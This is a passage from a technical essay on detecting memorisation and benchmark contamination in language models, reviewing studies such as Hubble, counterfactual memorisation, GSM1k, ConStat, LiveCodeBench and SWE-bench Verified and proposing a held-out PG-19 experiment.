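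Paraphrases and translations usually go completely undetected. This may not matter much for a test of cross-entropy, since a paraphrase conveys what happens next but not the exact words. Wei and colleagues trained models on one of two sentences with the same meaning, and the models began to favor the wording they had trained on after as few as four copies. But models can also learn content from paraphrases, and those trained only on paraphrased biographies could still supply many of the personal details in them.

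A search also covers only the text in the index, so it can't find a book that the developer added in a later, unpublished stage of training.

### Overlap that any two stories would have

Searches also produce meaningless matches, because unrelated texts share stock phrases. *StoryScope* has a simple control for this. The study took more than 10,000 short stories from Books3, had a model infer a writing prompt from each one, and had five models write new stories from the prompts. To check whether the new stories copied the originals, it flagged any pair that shared a run of 13 tokens. It then counted only the overlap beyond what it found after shuffling the human stories, which paired each new story with the wrong original.

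They flagged 352 of 50,672 comparisons, or 0.70 per cent. The rate ranged from 0.43 per cent for Kimi K2.5 to 1.17 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. The strongest cases were mostly frequently reprinted classics such as *The Yellow Wallpaper*, *The Legend of Sleepy Hollow* and *Heart of Darkness*, all old enough to be in PG-19. A stricter test, which required a shared run of at least 30 tokens and several other matches, flagged only 73 comparisons.

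The researchers searched the models' output and don't treat the results as proof of what was in the training data. Shuffling also can't control for names or details from the original story that were included in a prompt. The same idea would still be useful when searching a training set. If stories written after the cutoff share as many eight-word sequences with the training text as PG-19 books do, matches of that length are not evidence of membership.

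### Deleting text and training again

Suppose a search does find and remove every exact copy of a passage. Liu and colleagues tested whether a model could still recite it:

1. They trained a model on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages.
2. They took the first 50 tokens of every training document and gave the model the first 25. They kept the sequences for which its most probable continuation matched the other 25 exactly.
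3. They deleted these sequences from the training text.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on what remained and gave it the same prompts.

With a model of 1.6 billion parameters, step 2 produced 151,598 sequences. The researchers tried four deletion rules. The weakest removed only exact copies of these sequences, and the other three removed any 50-token stretch that shared a shorter run of tokens with one of them.

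| Run of tokens that triggered deletion | Training text left | Sequences the new model still completed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (exact copies) | 99.95% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 69% | 1.1% |

Models with 0.3 to 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results.

Near-copies explain most of the 40 per cent. Searching for them took a lot of computation, so Liu and colleagues examined only six of the surviving sequences closely, and found near-copies of each. One was the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, which other pages had reproduced with different capitals or with words missing. Another was an advertisement for custom essays that appeared on many pages with a new title each time. Under the strictest rule, the surviving sequences were mostly patterns that a model can continue without having been trained on them, such as the alphabet or the ten times table. The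 researchers found no case of a model producing an original passage that happened to match.

Chance also affected which sequences were completed. Across five training runs on the text without exact copies, the share of completed sequences stayed between 39.6 and 43.6 per cent, but only 23 per cent of the sequences were completed in all five runs.

The 40 per cent figure does not apply to ordinary prose, because every sequence had already passed the completion test once and the openings of web pages are unusually repetitive. A passage from the middle of an obscure novel should have far fewer near-copies, unless the training text includes another edition.

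The experiment makes "unseen" much harder to define. If a text counts as unseen whenever the training data contains no exact copy of it, a model may still be able to recite it. Requiring that no five-token run matches is fairly safe but impossible to apply to books, because any novel or fan story will contain runs such as "at the end of the". In this experiment, that rule removed 31 per cent of the training text. A run length between these extremes has some of both problems.

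It is easy to beat an overlap check deliberately. Liu and colleagues took recent texts of about 1,000 characters and made up to 2,000 garbled versions of each. In one set, they replaced half the tokens with random ones, at different positions in each version. After extra training on these versions, even a model with half a billion parameters could recite the clean text. Several bad scans of the same old book, each with different errors, might unintentionally have a similar effect.

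### Counterfactual memorisation

One way around the problem is to stop asking how similar two texts are and measure what a text does to the model. In 2023 Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, defined the memorisation of a text x as

mem(x) = E[accuracy on x | x in training] − E[accuracy on x | x not in training]

Accuracy means the same as in the vector study, with teacher forcing. E is the average over many training runs, each with a different random selection of documents. If models predict 45 per cent of a story's tokens correctly after training on it and 30 per cent without training on it, the story's score is 0.15.

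The same definition works in bits, with the order reversed because a lower cross-entropy is better:

M(x) = E[H(x) | x not in training] − E[H(x) | x in training]

Comparing PG-19 with fanfiction is meant to estimate M, the average of this quantity over a set of books. A tester can measure the second term directly for a model that trained on PG-19. The first term requires a model that never trained on the book, so the fanfiction comparison substitutes the PG-19-trained model's cross-entropy on a new story.

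Zhang and colleagues measured both terms by training 400 small models for each of three text collections. Each model was trained on a random quarter of about two million documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from that of about 300, so the same 400 models could be used to score every document. With far fewer models the scores were unreliable, and rankings from separate groups of models began to agree well only at around 96 models per group.

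Models that had trained on a news report about a Texas student's suspension predicted 28 percentage points more of its tokens correctly than models that had not, a score of 0.28. Two near-identical reports about stock options scored only 0.036. (Scores in this study are high because every model went through its training text 60 times.) Among news articles with near-duplicates, the score fell as the number of duplicates rose (correlation −0.39), because a model that is missing one copy can learn the text from another.

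This matters for famous books. If a model's training text includes forty copies of *Frankenstein*, removing the PG-19 copy would change almost nothing, so the counterfactual memorisation of that copy would be close to zero even if the model could recite the whole novel. To measure how far memory distorts a score, a tester needs to remove every copy. A new story stands in for a book with every copy removed, since ideally the training text contains no copy of it.

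### Hubble and its inserted passages

Training 400 large models would be very expensive. Wei and colleagues used a cheaper design for Hubble, a family of models they built to study memorisation. They trained models in pairs, with a *standard* model trained on ordinary web pages and a *perturbed* model trained on nearly the same pages with extra texts inserted between documents. The eight main models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens.

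The inserted texts included 1,000-character passages from Project Gutenberg. To vary popularity, the researchers took some passages from books with more than 5,000 downloads and others from books with fewer than 100. They first removed documents that matched any of the inserted texts, which made up less than 0.002 per cent of the training set. They then randomly assigned each passage to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. All the insertions, which also included biographies and test questions, made up 0.08 per cent of the smaller training set and 0.016 per cent of the larger one.

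Passages with zero copies are the ideal comparison set. They match the inserted passages in age, genre and formatting because each passage was assigned to its group at random. The standard model adds a second comparison by showing how well a similar model predicts the same passage without having trained on it.

The results below show how well two membership scores separated the inserted passages from the zero-copy ones, for the unpopular books and the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. Min-K%++ is a later version of Min-K% Prob that also uses the probabilities the model assigned to the other possible tokens.

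| Copies in training | AUC, plain loss | AUC, Min-K%++ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.545 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.620 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.813 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 0.987 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 0.949 |

(The original Min-K% Prob has exactly the same AUC as plain loss in every row, which is odd for a score that is supposed to ignore most of the tokens.)

The first two rows are the most relevant to PG-19, because the Pile contains two or three copies of each PG-19 book. An AUC of 0.539 is a very small effect. If losses are normally distributed across passages with a standard deviation of 0.35 bits per token, as in the 2026 cache study, one copy lowered the loss by about 0.05 bits per token and four copies lowered it by about 0.07. Short passages probably vary more, which would make both reductions somewhat larger. Even so, the estimate is close to the 0.06 bits that the capacity figures of Morris and colleagues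 imply for Pythia-1.4B, although the two calculations have little in common.

Several other results help to predict how much PG-19 a given model has memorised:

- Larger training sets dilute memory. With the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than models trained on 100 billion. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion, so a single copy should matter even less there, although a bigger collection of web pages is also likely to contain more copies.
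- Larger models memorise more, and need fewer copies to do it.
- Late text is memorised better. When the researchers inserted passages only in the first quarter of training, the final model had forgotten them. When they inserted them only in the last quarter, it memorised more than a model that met them throughout. A developer who saves long books for the end of training would therefore make PG-19 a worse test.
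- Loss detects memory earlier than extraction. For recent Wikipedia passages, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller set showed a clear effect on loss at four copies, but an effect on exact recitation only at 16.

Wei and colleagues expected the Hubble models to memorise popular books better than unpopular ones, because people discuss them more online. The smaller models showed no noticeable difference, and the larger ones only a slight one. Yet in studies of finished models, the books that models reproduce are the popular ones. This is probably because popular books usually have more copies in the training data, whereas the Hubble researchers fixed the number of copies. If so, a PG-19 user can treat a book's fame as a rough guide to how often it has been copied, but fame itself has little effect on memorisation.

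Another result from Hubble shows why the comparison set should come from the same source as the text being tested. The perturbed models also predicted zero-copy biographies better than the standard models did. They had trained on other biographies built from the same template and had learned its style. A tester who compared the inserted biographies with unrelated new text would have counted this general improvement as memory of particular biographies. A model's familiarity with Victorian prose can mislead a tester of PG-19 in the same way.

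### Documents about events that never happened

Researchers can create new text instead of waiting for it to appear. In *FICTIONALQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent events and write about each one in five styles: news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. They then further trained Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5 per cent invented documents and 95 per cent ordinary web text, and held back some of the invented documents for comparison.

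The models learned to recite the documents they trained on, but they almost never produced the exact last 50 tokens of the held-out documents, before or during the extra training. Invented documents therefore work well as a control for extraction. They avoid the problem of uncertain posting dates, and anyone can generate a new set when the old one leaks.

They were less successful as a control for knowledge. The researchers also wrote multiple-choice questions about the events, and training improved the models' answers almost as much for events whose documents had all been held back as for events in the training documents. Kirchenbauer and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from learning facts and how much from learning the style of the collection, and they suspect that the invented events overlap more than they intended.

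Machine-written imitations of Victorian novels would have the same problem as a control for PG-19, and like other machine-written text, they would probably also be too easy to predict. Real old books are better if researchers can keep some of them out of training.

### Holding out part of PG-19

A direct test of PG-19 would combine Hubble's random assignment with whole books:

1. Draw 3,000 of the 28,602 training books at random and divide them at random into groups A, B and C of 1,000 each.
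2. Search the rest of the training text for other copies of these books, including imperfect ones, and remove them.
3. Train two models on the same web pages and the remaining 25,602 books, in the same order. Add group A to the first model's training text and group B to the second's. Neither model trains on group C.
4. Measure the cross-entropy of every book under both models, and do the same for a set of new fanfiction.

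Both models train on plenty of old fiction, so familiarity with Victorian prose is the same for both. Here is an invented set of results, in bits per token:

| Texts | First model (trained on A) | Second model (trained on B) |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Group B | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Group C | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| New fanfiction | 3.1 | 3.1 |

Training on a book saves 0.1 bits in both groups (3.2 − 3.1 for group A and 3.3 − 3.2 for group B). Group B is harder than group A in this example, but that doesn't affect the result, because the test compares two models on the same books. Group C is the negative control, and the two models should predict it equally well.

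The last row tests the fanfiction method itself. A tester with only the first model would see no gap between the fanfiction and group A, and miss the 0.1 bits that memorisation saved. Running the vector experiment on the same texts would show whether a saving of that size measurably affects capacity.

The work of Zhang and colleagues shows that two models are too few to rank individual books by how well a model has memorised them, but two should be enough to estimate an average over 2,000 books. Even one model would give a useful answer. If average loss varies between books with a standard deviation of 0.35 bits per token, the difference in mean loss between 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen books has a standard error of about 0.016 bits per token, small enough to detect a reduction of 0.06.

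The main cost is training. Wei and colleagues needed 1,130 GPU-hours to train a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, and 7,620 to train an 8-billion-parameter one. A pair of models would therefore take about 2,300 GPU-hours at the smaller size or 15,200 at the larger, which is about $4,500 or $30,000 at an assumed price of $2 an hour. A pilot could be cheaper, since Liu and colleagues trained their 1.6-billion-parameter model in eight days on one H100 GPU. Training a pair of 8-billion-parameter models on 15 trillion tokens, as many as Llama 3.1 used, would take 2.3 million GPU-hours at Wei and colleagues' rate, or about $4.6 million.

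As a first step that requires no training, a tester could use the public Hubble models to score Hubble's zero-copy Gutenberg passages and new fanfiction passages of the same length. Neither set was in the training data, so the gap between their scores would measure the difference in difficulty, D(new) − D(old), which the fanfiction comparison has to assume is zero. The result would be specific to these models, which were trained mostly on web pages and may predict old prose less well than Pythia does.

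Outsiders can't run the full experiment on a closed model, or even on Llama 3.1, because they don't have the training text. Results from smaller models are only a rough guide to what these models have memorised, since model size, dilution and the order of training all change the effect. The developer could get a much better estimate with almost no extra effort by leaving 1,000 random PG-19 books and their copies out of the next training run, and publishing the list when the model is released.

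## Checking benchmark scores for contamination

Developers mostly advertise their models with scores on *benchmarks* made up of a fixed set of questions with right answers. The score is the share of questions the model answers correctly. Old benchmarks have the same problem as PG-19, because their questions have been on the web for years. Researchers have tried the same remedy, giving the model new questions to see whether its accuracy drops. As with old and new prose, the drop reflects both memorisation and any difference in difficulty. But it is much easier to write a new arithmetic problem as hard as an old one than to find a new story as hard to predict as a Victorian novel.

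### A newly written twin

OpenAI published GSM8k, a set of 8,500 school arithmetic problems, in 2021. By 2024 the best models solved over 95 per cent of the test problems. To find out how much of this came from memorisation, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write GSM1k, a matching set of 1,205 problems, without help from language models.

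The writers saw three GSM8k problems and had to write a new one that took the same number of steps. The researchers then discarded problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8k. To check the match, they asked people to pick out the one new problem from a set of five. People succeeded 21.8 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 20 per cent. In a timed test, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new test may be slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8k, also did about equally well on both, but they are so weak that they probably solved few problems of either kind.

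The models with the largest drops scored 8 per cent lower on the new problems. Phi and Mistral models of almost every size scored lower, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Even Phi-2, which dropped 6 per cent, still solved over half of the new problems.

Memorisation seems to explain only part of these drops. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models had trained on a few GSM8k problems but showed almost no drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers trained on very similar problems, or released whichever version of a model did best on the test. Either would inflate a score even if the model's training data contained no test questions.

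### When the new test is simply harder

Most new tests are not matched this well. Suppose four models take an old test and a new one, with these invented scores:

| Model | Old test | New test | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 10 |
| B | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| C | 60% | 50% | 10 |
| D | 80% | 60% | 20 |

Memory probably doesn't explain all of model D's 20-point drop, because the other three models lost 10 points each, which suggests that the new test is harder. Like D, model B got 60 per cent on the new test, but it got 70 per cent on the old one, so D should have got about 70 per cent there too. It got 80, and the extra 10 points need an explanation other than difficulty.

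Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, turned this reasoning into a statistical test:

1. Run about 20 reference models on both tests.
2. Fit a curve H that predicts a model's old score from its new score.
3. Use the curve to predict the old score of the model under suspicion, and subtract this from its real old score.
4. Repeat the calculation with random resamples of the models and questions, to see how large a difference chance could produce.

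The estimated inflation is

δ = S(old) − H(S(new))

The paper illustrates this with a model that gets 60 per cent on the new test. The curve predicts 37 per cent on the old test, but the model gets 72 per cent, so δ is 35 points.

Dekoninck and colleagues tested the method on models they had deliberately trained on benchmark questions. They detected 98 per cent of these models when they used newly generated questions as the second test, and the estimated inflation closely followed the true inflation. Among public models, Llama-3-70B scored 7.6 points higher than expected on ARC, a science exam, and Mistral-7B scored 8.3 points higher than expected on GSM8k.

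The method fails if all the models were trained on the old test. Suppose the two tests in the table are equally hard, and models A, B and C each gained 10 points from memorisation. The scores would be the same, but all of D's 20 points would come from memorisation, and the method would detect only 10. Dekoninck and colleagues acknowledge that they measure inflation only relative to the reference models. To limit the problem, they tested each reference model against the others and dropped Mistral-7B. They also added an imaginary model that guesses at random, which cannot have memorised anything.

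### Dated questions

Programming contests publish new, dated problems every week. In *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) collected 511 problems published from May 2023 to May 2024 and compared each model's scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff. On problems from LeetCode, one of three contest sites in the study, GPT-4o did considerably worse on those published from November 2023 on, which matches its stated cutoff. A DeepSeek model released in September 2023 did worse on LeetCode problems published from that month on. Scores on AtCoder, another of the sites, stayed fairly stable. Jain and colleagues concluded that both models had probably trained on the older LeetCode problems.

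Many benchmarks now use dates in this way. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), a successor to LiveCodeBench, draws on the judgement of olympiad medallists. LiveBench collects recent questions on other subjects, and AntiLeak-Bench builds questions from facts that only recently became true. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) applies the idea to running text by regularly scoring models on how well they compress newly published material.

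Scores can also drop after the cutoff without contamination. A model's training data legitimately gives it more information about the months before its cutoff than about the months after, and that information becomes more outdated with time. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) scored five leading models' forecasts of events that were all decided after the models' cutoffs, so no model could have memorised an outcome. It then split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, which testers usually interpret as a sign of contamination.

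They also proved that comparing scores from before and after a cutoff can never distinguish memory from this kind of familiarity, however many questions there are. Scores that stay flat across the cutoff therefore don't show that a test is uncontaminated.

Their solution was to compare GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with models whose cutoffs were in 2025, a form of difference in differences, and look for a sudden drop at each of six dates. Familiarity should fade gradually, while memory of the answers should stop abruptly at a model's own cutoff. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o's advantage fell by 9.0 points at its cutoff in October 2023, and Claude's fell by 9.5 points at its cutoff in April 2024. Neither model had a significant drop at any other date. This is much better evidence of memorisation than the original drop, because if the contest problems had simply become harder in late 2023, Claude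 should have done worse then too.

On the forecasting questions, the same approach showed no significant drop at the cutoffs of four newer models, but a separate comparison with archived forecasts showed one for GPT-5.5. Zhang and Stadie report the smallest effect each comparison could reliably detect, and say that a null result does not rule out a smaller effect.

Even a faint memory of an event can greatly improve a model's score on a forecasting question. Suppose a model with no such memory would give a 60 per cent chance to an event that then happened. Its squared error, the usual penalty for forecasts, is 0.4², or 0.16. If a vague memory raises the forecast to 80 per cent, halfway to certainty, the error falls by three quarters, to 0.04. If the penalty is measured in bits, as for PG-19, the same change reduces it by 56 per cent.

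### Do scores really fall after the cutoff?

Other studies have found no fall, and the form of the questions seems to be one reason. For *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) collected mathematics and physics papers posted over 26 months and had a language model turn the theorems into 1,643 multi-step questions. They tested eight models with different cutoffs. Accuracy was 2.2 percentage points higher on questions from papers posted after the cutoff, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.6 to 3.8. They can't explain the rise, but suggest that recent papers may contain more trivial results, which would make the newer questions easier.

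They then blanked out words in the abstracts of papers from the same source and asked models to fill them in. This time accuracy fell after the cutoff, by 3.5 to 5.3 points for the three models they tried on one set of papers and by 0.7 to 2.3 points for three models on another. By contrast, rewording the LiveCodeBench problems removed the earlier drop for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, although the same solutions still worked.

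To find out why, Zhang and colleagues took 40 papers that they knew were in OLMo 2 7B's training data and estimated which training documents had most influenced the model's answers. The source paper ranked first 77.5 per cent of the time for fill-in-the-blank questions and 17.5 per cent of the time for the generated questions. They conclude that scores can stay level even when a model has trained on the source. Predicting the next word of a novel is much more like filling in a blank than solving a problem based on the novel, so a test on PG-19 should be among those more sensitive to contamination.

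*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) compared successive editions of Poland's exams for doctors and dentists, and also found that models did not do consistently worse on editions from after their training cutoffs. Scores for 2025 were often close to the average for 2020 to 2024. This makes a large benefit from memorisation less likely, but the exams may vary in difficulty from year to year.

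*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found a large effect on rankings instead. It ranked models on 208 forecasting questions and separately on 94 that were free of contamination. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.53. Claude Opus fell from second place to ninth, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B rose from 14th to sixth. Some of this change is probably noise, because 94 questions are too few to rank similar models reliably, and 46 of them were not in the original 208.

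A model's training cutoff can also be uncertain. Google gives Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview a cutoff of January 2025 but released it in February 2026. Problems from the July 2025 International Physics Olympiad could therefore have entered its later training, according to *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026).

### The published order and planted strings

A tester can also look for contamination without any new questions. A benchmark usually comes as a file, with its questions in some arbitrary order. A model that has never seen the file has no reason to prefer that order to any other, but a model that trained on it may have learned which question follows which. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, built a test on this:

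1. Compute the probability that the model gives to the whole file in its published order.
2. Shuffle the questions many times, and compute the probability of each shuffled version.
3. Count how many shuffled versions are more probable than the published one.

If 2 of 99 shuffled versions are more probable than the original, the p-value is (2 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.03. This is a real false positive rate, and the tester doesn't need any unseen text to calculate it. Difficulty doesn't affect the result because the original and shuffled versions contain the same questions.

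Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia and ten test sets. Their contamination test detected all seven sets that appeared ten or more times and none of the three that appeared once. In further runs, it became reliable at around four copies. Missing a single copy may not matter much. Zhang and Stadie reanalysed the published results for the Hubble models and found that one copy of a benchmark question raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, 16 copies by 21 points and 256 copies by 40.

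The order test needs the model's token probabilities, which are unavailable for many commercial models. It misses reworded or reordered copies, and it gives false alarms if the published order is meaningful. Oren and colleagues set aside 14 of the 57 files in MMLU because the test flagged them for at least one of two models that could not have been trained on them. One of those models, BioMedLM, was trained only on biomedical papers.

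They found little contamination in real models. They tested LLaMA 2, Mistral 7B, Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL on seven benchmarks other than MMLU, and only Mistral's result on ARC was significant, barely so after allowing for the number of tests. They also saw signs of mild contamination by MMLU in LLaMA 2 and Mistral. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) ran the same test on multilingual benchmarks and flagged every model except one version of Gemma. Some of these may be false alarms. XQUAD, for instance, has several questions about each passage, and any model would assign a higher probability to an order that keeps them together. But this should have affected the Gemma version that wasn't flagged too.

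For PG-19, the order test is useless, since the chapters of a novel have a natural order that any competent model would prefer.

Some models now reveal the published order without any statistics. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four *base models*, meaning models before any training as a chatbot. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out the next questions in the test set, in order and with their answers. It even copied the misspelling "examble" from HumanEval, a coding test. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question and the reference answer. They then recomputed each model's average over 20 benchmarks with all leaked questions marked wrong:

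| Model | HumanEval leaked | OpenBookQA leaked | GSM8k leaked | Average score | Leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 9.1% | 0% | 0.8% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 6.7% | 0% | 5.1% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 73.8% | 0% | 4.4% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. The leak is certain, but the last column overstates its effect, because a model might have solved many of these questions without it. ERNIE's score on HumanEval drops from 100 to 3.66 per cent, but the original 100 means it also solved the few problems it hadn't recited. On GSM8k, the published figures imply that it solved about 92 per cent of the problems it could recite and 86 per cent of the others. If the two groups are equally hard, being able to recite a problem raised the model's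 chance of solving it by about 6 percentage points, whereas the adjustment lowers its score by 74. The effect could be larger, since the model may have memorised some of the other problems too weakly to recite them.

A *canary string* is a long random string that the makers of a benchmark put in every file. Developers can search their training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. If they don't, anyone who can prompt the finished model can ask it to complete the string. The chance of guessing 32 random hexadecimal characters is about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸, so a correct completion means that the string was in the training data. But neither method works if someone copies the questions without the string, and a model may have learned the string from a web page that discusses it. Anyone who publishes a new comparison set could include a canary string and remove it before scoring.

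### Rewording the questions

If a model has memorised the wording of a question, it should do worse when the wording changes. This check needs only the model's answers, so it works on any commercial model. It misses contamination when the model has learned the answer well enough to recognise the question in another form. Dekoninck and colleagues found no reference model that did significantly worse than the others on reworded questions, but they found five cases of inflated scores when they used completely new questions.

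Rewording can also make a question harder. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated an earlier study that had changed the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8 to 62.5 per cent and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's from 83.8 to 68.0 per cent. The researchers see this as a sign of overfitting. It may be, but one would also expect such similar drops, 13.3 and 15.8 points, if the changed tasks were harder.

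In March 2026 Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, used three methods on MMLU, the large multiple-choice exam, and got very different results:

| Method | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search the web for the question and its answer | 513 | 13.8% found |
| Refer to the subject of the question indirectly | 100 | Accuracy fell by 7.0 points |
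| Hide a word or a wrong option and ask the model to restore it | 513 | 72.5% flagged |

These results can differ because each method measures something different. A web search can show that a question was available to developers, but not that they used it. The 7.0 points are a change in accuracy, which does not measure how many questions a model has seen. Only the last method tests what the models remember, and its 72.5 per cent is almost certainly too high because the researchers compare it with the chance of picking the right word at random. As with the name cloze, they needed to measure how often models succeed on text they have never seen.

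The study has other weaknesses. It covers only nine questions per subject, so its figure of 66.7 per cent for philosophy represents six questions out of nine. It also estimates that contamination raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points, but it calculated this by multiplying accuracy by the share of contaminated questions and by 0.4, without measuring any gain. It gives the average drop from indirect wording as 7.0 points in one table and 11.5 in another.

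DeepSeek-R1's results look like the product of a technical fault. It got only 29 per cent of the original questions right, barely better than guessing among four options, and never restored a hidden word or option exactly. Reddy M and Karmakar attribute this to "distributed memorization". A simpler explanation is that their program misread the model's long answers.

The differences between the other models are more informative than the average. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B each lost 14.6 points when the wording became indirect, while GPT-4o gained 0.6. A general increase in difficulty can't easily explain this gap, although GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it wrote the new versions.

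### OpenAI gives up on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model has to fix each bug, and its fix must pass tests the model cannot see. OpenAI created this version in 2024 and used it to track its own models' progress. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores and advised other developers to do the same (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, also marks the benchmark as flawed (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*).

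One reason was bad tests. OpenAI's engineers examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. Some tests required a particular function name that was not in the bug report. The rate for all 500 problems is probably lower, because the engineers examined ones that o3 struggled with.

The other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the report did not ask for. The model's written reasoning included the parameter and the approximate version of the software that had introduced it. Faulty tests can therefore give a model that has seen the original fix a higher score than one that programs better but has not seen it.

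OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. Each model reproduced the original fix or details of the task text for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so after getting only a task's ID number, which is hard to explain unless it was trained on the material. These examples establish contamination, but OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorised or how many points this added to its score.

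Comparing a model with its predecessor can help rule out lucky guesses. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* asked two versions of Kimi to list their instructions for 66 programming tasks. The newer one listed rules that appeared only in the hidden tests for 51.5 per cent of the tasks, and the older one for 9.1 per cent. Some of these rules can be guessed, such as the ranges of four singing voices, which the newer model gave correctly in one task and which any harmony textbook contains. The older model's rate gives some idea of how often models guess correctly, though a weaker model may also be worse at guessing.

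OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where the same kind of questioning found fewer and milder cases. It also wants more tests that experts write privately, and suggests putting passwords on published test files.

### Improving the fanfiction comparison

The GSM1k researchers used people to check difficulty, and a similar check could work for PG-19. Readers who don't know the texts could guess the next word in passages from old books and new stories, and the tester could keep two sets that the readers find equally hard. Matching the sets by the tested model's own cross-entropy would hide memorisation, because it would pair each memorised book with a story that is easier to begin with.

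Using several models helps only if some of them have not seen the old books. All six models that Kuratov and colleagues compared had probably trained on those books, so a benefit they all shared would look like a difference in difficulty, as with models A, B and C. Adding a model that never trained on the books would help, provided it is about as good with old prose as the others. A poor match can raise the contamination estimate. Zhang and Stadie found no significant contamination in Qwen3.5 when they used GPT-5 as the comparison model, but with the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo the estimate rose to 0.055, about as large as the false alarms in their first experiment.

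A study that reports a null result should also report the smallest effect it could reliably have detected. Zhang and Stadie set this at 2.8 times the standard error, which gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size. By that rule, the vector study could reliably have detected a difference in token gain of about 84 tokens or more for Llama-3.1-8B, which is 8 per cent of the gain on fanfiction. In the worst case for shared stories, the smallest detectable difference is about 115 tokens, or 11 per cent.
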